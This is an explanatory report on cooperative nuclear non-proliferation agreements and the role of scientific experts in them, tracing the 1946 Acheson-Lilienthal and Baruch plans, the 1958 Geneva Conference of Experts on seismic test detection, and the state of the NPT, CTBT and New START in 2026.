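# Cooperative nuclear non-proliferation agreements and the role of experts in their creation

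## What the agreements do and where experts come in

Nuclear non-proliferation agreements are treaties and other arrangements meant to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, or to make acquiring them harder. The largest, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), has 191 member states. Others ban nuclear tests, set up inspections between two neighbours or limit the programme of a single country. Test bans count as non-proliferation agreements because governments meant them partly to slow the spread of weapons. A country will find it harder to trust a new weapon design if it cannot test it.

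Diplomats negotiate these agreements, but much of their content is technical. Since 1946 governments have asked physicists, seismologists, chemists and nuclear engineers such questions as how much uranium a bomb needs and whether instruments a thousand kilometres away can tell a small explosion from an earthquake. These experts have often disagreed, and their answers have contributed to the failure of some agreements and the creation of others.

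### Fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which in practice means uranium-235 or plutonium. The atoms of such material split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, so a chain reaction can build up almost instantly. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Producing either material takes large and costly plants, whereas the basic principles of bomb design have been public for decades. The plants that made the material took roughly four-fifths of the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs. A state without the material cannot build a bomb, however good its physicists are, and inspectors can find and measure plants and stocks far more easily than they can find knowledge.

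The difficulty is that civil nuclear power uses the same processes. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, now usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90%, according to the Associated Press in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). On the usual measure of enrichment effort, a plant that has reached 4.5% has already done about two-thirds of the work of reaching 90%, and at 60% it has done nearly all of it. This is because most of the unwanted atoms are removed early. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while fuel at 4.5% contains about 21.

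As a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Reprocessing means dissolving the spent fuel and chemically separating the plutonium. The chemistry is much the same whether a country wants the plutonium for fresh reactor fuel or for a bomb.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out the making of one bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. By the agency's count, Iran has 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is consistent with the warning from the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, that the stock could yield as many as ten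 bombs. The unit is a convention, and a skilled designer might build a bomb with less. Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb after deciding to do so. It does not include the time needed to turn the material into a weapon.

### The main agreements

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits them underground. The United States and the Soviet Union had first discussed a complete ban but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections (visits by inspectors to the place of a suspected violation), according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). The partial treaty has no such inspections, and each party monitors the others with its own satellites and instruments. The nuclear powers continued testing underground to develop new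 weapons, as described in *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, the international physicians' movement against nuclear war.

The NPT, in force since 1970, is a bargain between two classes of member. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because each exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and in Article VI they undertake to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

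The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allowed. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, after the negotiating conference in Geneva, which works by consensus, failed to agree on it. Its monitoring network detects seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive traces, and sends the data to a centre in Vienna. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force, which requires ratification by all 44 states it lists. President Clinton signed it for the United States on 24 September 1996, but thirty years later it had still not taken effect, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

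The 2015 deal with Iran is a political agreement about one country. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep its stock to 300 kg or less and accept closer inspection. In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union offered relief from sanctions. The American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the agreed limits, building up a stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

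### Checks inside a state and checks between rivals

Verification is how parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it, and it works differently depending on who is checking whom. Under the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a state's civil nuclear industry on behalf of all members. The state declares its nuclear material and plants, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements, samples, seals and camera records. A state that has renounced nuclear weapons should have no weapon secrets for inspectors to find. If its accounts do not add up, the matter goes to the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors, which can refer it to the UN Security Council.

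Rival nuclear powers worry instead that the other side will gain a military advantage. The first American and Soviet agreements on strategic weapons, in 1972, relied entirely on "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites and other intelligence systems that each side runs itself. Inspectors began to visit missile sites only under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987. Even then, the two sides mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers. Mayhew and colleagues explain that this was because the treaties aimed to prevent a surprise first strike, and a warhead in storage cannot be used in one.

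Inspecting warheads can also expose secret design information. In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to inspect material from weapons without revealing how the weapons were built. Their solution was an "information barrier", in which the equipment takes detailed measurements but shows the inspector only whether the material has certain agreed properties. The project lapsed when political interest faded, before the parties had resolved how each side could trust the equipment.

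The CTBT falls between these arrangements. An international staff runs the stations and circulates the data, but each government decides for itself what to conclude from the data.

### Where experts come in

Experts can take part in an agreement at five stages. They can raise the problem, as researchers on radioactive fallout did in the 1950s. They can draft terms. In March 1946 a board of consultants gave the American government a plan for international control of atomic energy, and the proposal that the United States took to the United Nations that June drew largely on it. Experts can also design the verification system. After signature they can argue for or against ratification, the domestic act, often a vote in parliament, by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. Finally, they can run the verification system, as IAEA inspectors and the analysts at the test-ban data centre do. Success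 at one stage need not carry over to the next, since a monitoring system that satisfies the negotiators may not satisfy the United States Senate.

Experts' knowledge, independence and credibility depend largely on whom they work for. Government scientists in ministries, intelligence agencies and official advisory committees see classified evidence but cannot always contradict their employer in public. Staff at weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States, know the most about what a country could learn by cheating with a secret test, but their institutions have a stake in designing and testing weapons. Independent academics can publish and dissent, but they often lack classified data, and many have depended on government grants. Scientists abroad may have access to records and test sites that nobody else can reach, and a government may believe its own scientists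 when it would not believe a rival's.

People move between these groups. Adam Bernstein, who co-wrote *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, spent nearly three decades at American national laboratories. His co-author Nikolai Sokov took part in arms negotiations for the Soviet and Russian foreign ministries.

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share policy aims, standards of evidence and beliefs about causes. They theorise that such a network can change what governments want from an agreement and how they pursue it.

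Most arguments over verification mix the technical question of how well a system detects cheating with the political question of how much undetected cheating is acceptable. Suppose a seismic network has a 90% chance of detecting a one-kiloton test (an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and identifying it as an explosion. Seismologists can use data to challenge or defend that figure. If the chances are independent and a state tests three times, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the network will miss all three tests. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a political judgment that depends on what the cheater would gain from one small test, what the other side could do about it, and what both would do without a treaty.

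Technical and political judgments are hard to separate in practice. Even a "technical" figure for detection depends on how ingenious a cheater is assumed to be and how many false alarms from earthquakes are tolerated. Mayhew and colleagues describe selective checks of treaty data as giving "an acceptable level of probability" that inaccuracies will be discovered. Experts can estimate that probability, but they have no special authority to decide what level is acceptable.

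The same issue came up in May 2026, when the United States, France and Britain called for a better ability to detect tests "of any yield", so as to hold nuclear powers to the CTBT's zero-yield standard (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). No network can register an arbitrarily small explosion, so there will always be some gap between what the treaty bans and what can be detected, and governments will have to decide how large a gap they can accept.

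### The regime in late 2026

The agreements are in poor condition. The NPT's members meet every five years to review it. Their eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without a consensus document, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the draft from 13 pages to eight in search of agreement. The cuts included a passage on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. He never put the final text forward for adoption.

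Flatoff and Kimball trace the failure largely to a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on the line, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talk of disarmament. Better measurement would not have settled either dispute. The members' legal obligations continue, and the next review conference is due in 2031.

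Safeguards have meanwhile broken down in Iran, the country where other governments most want them. Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The agency has been unable to verify the stock of uranium enriched to 60% since then, although its guidelines call for a check every month. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first told it about in June 2025, just before the strikes. According to the Associated Press, Iran says that talks on inspections cannot resume while it faces threats of further attack; the United States and Israel struck again in February 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the IAEA board on 19 November that there was "no current technical reason" for keeping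 inspectors out. The two sides thus largely agree that the obstacle is political.

The United States and Russia no longer have a legally binding limit on their long-range nuclear weapons. New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for data exchanges and on-site inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020, when the pandemic began, and never resumed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year, without verification, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally answered. American officials want a new treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and addresses China's growing arsenal. China declines to join such talks at this stage. The lapse matters for non-proliferation because states without nuclear weapons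 promised not to acquire them in exchange for the commitment on disarmament in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The test ban rests on voluntary moratoriums. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of having already tested, which both countries deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Russia had ratified the CTBT in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. At the review conference, American diplomats alleged that China had carried out a test in 2020, and tried and failed to remove support for the CTBT from the draft. Much of the monitoring network works, but a shortage of money threatens it, according to *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

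On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If such talks take place, the United States may have fewer specialists to send. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points to budget cuts at the State Department, the government's nuclear non-proliferation office and the office that coordinates American intelligence, all of which would help carry out a successor to New START. The United Nations, by contrast, is adding a little expertise, with a new group of scientific and technical experts on verifying disarmament that should begin work in 2027.

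## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

The first attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by agreement came in 1946, when only the United States had them. Five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international body should own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The financier Bernard Baruch altered their plan and presented it to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union rejected it. The consultants relied on several technical claims that outsiders could not check, some of which were wrong.

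### Warnings during the war

Before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill, in May 1944, and Franklin Roosevelt, in August, to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on control. In a memorandum reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he warned that without an agreement, any temporary advantage might bring "a perpetual menace to human security". He did not explain how control would work. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression, but on 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in writing and called for enquiries into his activities (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

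A second warning came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project. On 1 June 1945 a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning. Ten days later a group of the laboratory's scientists under James Franck replied with the Franck Report. They argued that the American monopoly could last only a few years because scientists abroad already knew the basic facts. They also thought that if the United States used the bomb by surprise, it would struggle to persuade other countries that it wanted to abolish such weapons. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives instead.

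The group also suggested a method of control in which governments would ration uranium ore and account for it as plants turned it into fissile material, since "no paper agreement" would be enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds it unclear how far the Truman administration discussed the report. Project officials disliked the report enough to ink out sentences in every copy, according to the notes to a transcription of *The Franck Report* (1945).

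Government insiders disagreed about how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought twenty years more likely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after these estimates. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the episode written with AI in mind, reports that Groves nevertheless had more influence on Truman. He controlled who could see the secret evidence, and he could answer critics by pointing to what they did not know.

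After Hiroshima the scientists could speak more freely. They formed associations, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and called for international control. About thirty of them went to Washington in the last three months of 1945 to lobby and give interviews. This atomic scientists' movement tried, with little success, to convince the public that there was no single "atomic secret" to guard. It also devoted much of its effort to a separate dispute in Congress over whether the military or civilians should run the American programme.

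### The Board of Consultants

In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to the creation of a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government needed a proposal to put before it. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee on 7 January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. Acheson wanted technical advice and suggested a Board of Consultants. Groves tried unsuccessfully to have his own technical advisers appointed instead.

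The Board was led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Its other members were Chester Barnard, a telephone executive; Harry Winne, an engineer and vice president at General Electric; Charles Thomas, a chemist and vice president at Monsanto; and Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. They first met on 23 January and gave the work almost all their time for more than seven weeks. They toured Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and questioned scientists, industrialists and geologists. In their introduction to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), they write that their views were far apart at first and that they expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. They finished on 16 March, and the State Department published the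 report on 28 March.

Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and then did most of the drafting. He knew the bomb itself far better than they did, and the report's main technical ideas came from him. But Winne had worked on the Manhattan Project and Thomas had been its general chemical adviser, so Zaidi and Dafoe overstate the gap when they say that the others knew very little about atomic energy.

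### Why the Board rejected inspection alone

The simplest scheme would have let each state run its own mines, plants and reactors, provided it promised not to make bombs and admitted inspectors. The Board expected this to fail, for reasons that Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, sets out in detail. The first was that civil and military technology overlap. A state could divert material at any stage, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onward. They would also have to judge the operators' intentions, since the same plant could serve either purpose.

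The Board also foresaw human problems. Inspection on this scale would require many foreign inspectors with wide rights of entry, and the Board thought Americans would find them as obnoxious as anyone else would. Good scientists would not want to be policemen, and without good scientists the inspectors would fall behind the technology. States with their own plants would also suspect one another, which would give each a reason to start secret work.

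The Board therefore proposed to transfer the dangerous activities from states to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would mine uranium and thorium, enrich uranium, run the reactors that made plutonium and research atomic explosives. The Board called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve any of the three main problems of making a weapon: obtaining the raw material, producing uranium-235 or plutonium from it, and turning either into a bomb.

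Under this arrangement nobody would have to judge intent, because a government caught running a uranium mine would have broken the agreement whatever it wanted the uranium for. The other parties would also learn of the mine long before any bomb existed. The Authority's research would attract able staff and help them recognise new ways of cheating. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the agreement collapsed. The Board estimated that a government that seized the plants on its territory would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat.

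Inspectors would still have to search for undeclared mines and plants. Conant and Groves thought the consultants played down this need, and Lilienthal changed some of the wording to satisfy them.

The plan left part of the industry to states and companies, because the Board thought that a complete international monopoly would be unbearable in practice. Under licence from the Authority, they could use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and generate power in reactors that burned "denatured" fuel. The Board estimated that each kilowatt from such a power reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor that made its fuel. States and companies could thus run about half of a future nuclear power industry, provided that denaturing worked.

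### Denaturing

Denaturing fissile material means mixing in another isotope of the same element that spoils the material for a bomb but not for a reactor. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. For uranium, the added isotope is uranium-238. Mixing 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% with 19 kg of pure uranium-238 gives 20 kg at 4.5%, which can fuel a reactor but cannot explode. For plutonium, the natural choice is plutonium-240, whose atoms often split spontaneously and release neutrons. These neutrons tend to start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion.

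The Board's chapter on the subject, also in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, named neither isotope and gave no proportions. The consultants wrote that no known method could make an effective bomb from denatured material unless someone first removed the added isotope. Removing it would take complex plants, though smaller than the wartime ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. They thought a government that diverted the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. They warned that new discoveries could change these conclusions and that the Authority would have to keep reconsidering what was safe.

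Many readers missed the warnings. Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and wrote that the whole plan depended on it. It also noted that only a few insiders knew how it was done.

Groves then called together twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, among them Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg and Arthur Compton. The government released their statement on 9 April, twelve days after it had published the report. The statement appears in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The twelve estimated that a state would probably need between one and three years to build separation plants and process enough denatured material for a significant number of bombs. A state that already had the plants would need only some months. They wrote that without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, it would be "unwise to rely on denaturing" for even a year's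 delay. In some cases denatured material could still make a weapon, though a much less effective one. They expected denaturing to play "a helpful part" in the wider plan but rejected any system based on it alone.

The statement was more cautious than the report, but it was hardly independent. All twelve signers still worked for the Manhattan Project or advised it, and two of them, Oppenheimer and Thomas, had sat on the Board. The scientists blamed the public's confusion on the classification of the technical facts, but their correction also left those facts out. A physicist outside the project could guess which isotopes they meant but could not check how much a given mixture would weaken a bomb. Readers had to trust the estimate of one to three years, as they had trusted the Board's estimate of two to three.

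Secrecy affected other parts of the plan too. Wu notes that the Board wanted to keep thorium out of nationally run reactors but could not explain why, because the fact that neutrons turn thorium into a fissile form of uranium was still classified.

Wu wrote in 1972 that nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice after 25 years, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as technically impossible. The historian Gregg Herken, in the *Notes for Chapter Nine* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, calls it perhaps the weakest element of the plan and adds that Oppenheimer later acknowledged this.

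The verdict is fair for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device containing what it later described as reactor-grade plutonium, and the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium applies to material from power reactors as well as weapons-grade plutonium. Uranium, however, can be diluted so that nobody can build a bomb from it without enriching it again. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme in this way to make fuel for American power stations. As the twelve scientists recognised, dilution gives little protection against a state that already has an enrichment plant. Most of the work of enrichment is already done at 4.5%.

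The Board also misjudged the supply of uranium. It thought that rich ore occurred only in unusual geological conditions and that an international body could therefore manage the mines. Fred Searls, a mining engineer who advised Baruch, doubted this. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much uranium that control of the mines was no longer workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026).

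### Baruch, Gromyko and the end of the talks

Truman named Baruch as the American representative on the new UN commission on 18 March, two days after the Board finished its work. Baruch was 75 and had advised presidents of both parties, and Truman chose him mainly because Congress trusted him. He resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal report and refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. Apart from Searls, his chief advisers were bankers. The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to work under him, partly to remain free to criticise him in public.

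Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the international authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and wanted to stop the Security Council's permanent members from vetoing it. He also weakened the authority's control of mining, as American mining companies had lobbied him to do. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded by proposing to ban atomic weapons first and work out the controls afterwards.

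| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The international authority owns and runs them | States and companies may run them under the authority's control | States keep them |
| Plants that make fissile material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | States keep them |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a stage still to be negotiated | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
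| Violations | The consultants leave the response to governments | The Security Council punishes them, with no veto | Each state punishes them under its own laws, and the veto remains |

The consultants and Acheson's committee had unanimously opposed Baruch's proposed sanctions when the groups met. Lilienthal conceded that the original plan was only a warning system, but argued that no plan could offer absolute security. Baruch replied that the warning might be as short as three months. The dispute over the veto had little to do with timing, so a longer estimate would not have settled it. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a vote in the Security Council would not stop them.

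The order of the steps was harder to settle. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium resources, including those of the Soviet Union, while the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to reveal both at once. Gromyko's sequence was no better for the United States, which would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

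When the talks stalled, the delegates asked a scientific and technical committee whether effective control was possible. It reported in the autumn that the available scientific facts gave no reason to think it was impossible, but it declined to consider whether control was politically feasible. The Soviet member called the findings hypothetical because they rested on limited information, nearly all of it American. Meanwhile, Gromyko attacked inspection as a violation of sovereignty.

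At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the vote achieved nothing. The commission continued its talks until 1949, but neither side changed its position much. By then even Oppenheimer had given up. In 1947 he had urged the American delegation to withdraw.

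Denaturing played almost no part in this failure. Baruch had told the commission in his opening speech that the public overestimated denaturing, and the commission allowed for it in its reports only if someone proved that it worked.

### How much influence the experts had

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that technical experts had great influence over proposals but little over the decisions that followed. The evidence for the first point is strong. The government could hardly have produced the plan without Oppenheimer, and the plan's central institution, which five consultants had proposed in a report, became part of official American policy within three months.

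News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned public opinion against sharing information, and the scientists had no effective answer. Baruch's appointment also caught them unprepared. By then Oppenheimer had no access to President Truman because he had made a poor impression at their first meeting, in October 1945. Truman later described him as a "cry-baby scientist".

Yet Zaidi and Dafoe also consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin had fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American leaders saw the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army and expected to keep their lead for years. Soviet leaders would have seen any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to their state's survival.

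If that is right, the scientists' weakness in Washington did not cause the failure, and Oppenheimer would probably have failed in Baruch's place. The case therefore gives only limited support to Zaidi and Dafoe's advice that experts should learn politics and find allies. It shows that politically isolated scientists lost control of their plan, but not that better-connected ones would have got an agreement. There is also less evidence about Soviet intentions than about American ones, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. Wu mentions the argument that Stalin might have accepted inspectors if the United States had accepted Soviet control of Eastern Europe, though Stalin's commitment to his own bomb makes this doubtful.

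Of all the expert advice, Groves's may have mattered most. His estimate that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb helped persuade Truman that the American monopoly would last, which made concessions look unnecessary. Bush and Conant had a much more accurate estimate, but secrecy rules kept them from debating it with Groves. If Truman had believed them, the United States might have offered more, though Stalin would still have had to accept the offer.

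Wu instead faults the planners for paying little attention to what the Soviet Union could accept while they worked out what effective control would require. The consultants had deliberately left that question to the negotiators, and Baruch's team then treated the technical requirements as a reason not to bargain. When governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they left mines and plants under national control and relied on inspection, the arrangement that the Board had rejected.

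## Seismologists and the failed comprehensive test ban, 1958 to 1963

After the plans for international control of atomic energy failed, governments looked for a smaller first step. By 1957 the leading candidate was a ban on nuclear tests, which had become popular because of public alarm about radioactive fallout. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a complete ban from 1958 to 1963 without success. Much of the argument was about whether scientists could use instruments to distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake.

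Few people were equipped to answer, because only a few dozen institutions in the world practised seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the ground. These institutions rarely shared their paper records. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, Richards and Zavales (1996) put US national funding for the field at about $0.7 million a year before 1960. They also compare expert advice to the American government with what later tests revealed, and find that the official estimates were often much too pessimistic.

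### The Bethe panel

In January 1958 James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, set up a panel to assess how a test ban would affect American and Soviet weapons and how well the United States could detect cheating. It was chaired by Hans Bethe, one of the physicists who had corrected the public about denaturing in 1946. Every member worked on developing weapons or detecting foreign tests, according to *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants. The panel could consult seismologists but had none as members, and the State Department sent only a junior observer.

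The panel reported in April that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions as small as one or two kilotons. It also advised that a ban would carry little risk for the United States, because further testing would help the Soviet Union catch up. The National Security Council discussed the report for 45 minutes, about 40 on the military balance and five on detection, although the report gave the two subjects equal space.

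Richards and Zavales object that the panel judged the political value of a ban although it included no diplomats or political scientists. Edward Teller, a physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb and opposed a test ban, complained that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion, an issue he would soon raise again. Both criticisms were fair.

The panel's data on underground explosions came from one test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device that the United States had set off inside a mountain in Nevada on 19 September 1957. It was the first underground explosion to keep all its radioactive products below ground. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that instruments had detected the explosion only up to 400 km away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the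 same recording contains many signals of similar size within 24 hours. Staff at the Alaskan station knew in advance when to look, and an analyst without that knowledge might well have missed the explosion.

### Which should come first, technical talks or a political decision?

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a long series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did. Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides first study how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that technical experts could not solve a political problem and that their talks would only cause delay. The two countries had had a similar quarrel in 1946, when the United States wanted controls before a ban and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first.

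Eisenhower tried again on 28 April. He wrote that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet government took this to mean that a ban would follow once the experts had worked out the details, but the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a ban was feasible.

Khrushchev accepted on 9 May, which surprised Washington. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had thought acceptance extremely unlikely when the Americans made the same proposal earlier in April. The State Department had drafted the new letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, both of which opposed a test ban. The American government therefore entered the talks without having agreed on what it would do if they succeeded.

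### The Conference of Experts

At the Conference of Experts, held in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met scientists from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The United States chose its three delegates to balance opinion on a ban. Ernest Lawrence opposed it, Robert Bacher leaned towards it, and the chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, was considered neutral. Lawrence fell ill during the conference and died soon afterwards. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, while the American diplomats were all junior advisers.

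Dulles told reporters that the American scientists were to treat the matter as purely technical and would need no political guidance. But someone had to decide how large an explosion a monitoring system could be allowed to miss. Scientists had urged the administration to do so before the conference, but it had not.

The delegations agreed fairly easily on explosions in the air and the sea, which can be detected by their sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. The main dispute was over American plans to collect debris by aircraft, which the Soviet delegation feared would be used for spying. They settled on flights by the host country's aircraft, with foreign observers on board and routes fixed in advance.

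A deep underground explosion may release no debris, leaving seismic waves as the only signal to reach a distant station. The experts relied on a test called "first motion". An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing rock outwards in some directions and pulling it inwards in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. A clear downward first movement at any station shows that the event was an earthquake.

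An upward first movement at one station does little to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, so the Western scientists wanted clear readings from five. If an earthquake produced downward first movements at a random half of all stations, five stations would all record upward movements only about once in 32 times. The method could therefore identify most earthquakes, but it could never prove that an event was an explosion. It also required stations close enough to receive a strong signal, because the first movement had to stand out from the constant small vibrations of the ground.

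The number of stations thus depended on the smallest explosion the system had to identify. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up sound waves in the air, and wanted to use existing earthquake observatories to detect underground explosions. The Western delegates replied that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires at its own observatories to invert the recorded movement. They estimated that Fedorov's posts alone would identify 90% of 20-kiloton explosions but only 5% of one-kiloton explosions.

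Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, then calculated that identifying 90% of explosions down to one kiloton, with clear readings from five stations, would take about 650 posts worldwide. The Americans presented this figure as an illustration rather than a proposal, and Fedorov made clear that his government would not accept such a network.

The head of the British delegation, William Penney, offered a compromise of about ten ships and 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, the instruments that record ground movement. His system would identify about 90% of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage of those comparable to one kiloton. The conference adopted this plan, and its total of 170 to 180 posts, including the ships, remained the basis of negotiation for three years. The experts had cut the network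 to about a quarter of the size by designing it to identify explosions of five kilotons instead of one, not by finding a cheaper way to identify small explosions.

Choosing among the three control systems was a military and political decision. When Penney presented his plan, Fisk suggested that the report describe all three systems and their limits and leave the choice to governments, but Fedorov insisted on recommending just one. Fisk then tried for several days to find out whether Washington could accept Penney's system, but got no answer. The delegations recommended it anyway. Their report stated that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, and the public took this to mean that scientists had solved the problem of control.

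Under the plan, the network could not distinguish some 20 to 100 earthquakes a year from explosions of five kilotons or more. The report said the control organisation could send inspectors to such sites, but did not settle whether inspection would be automatic, as the West wanted, or would require a decision that the Soviet Union could veto.

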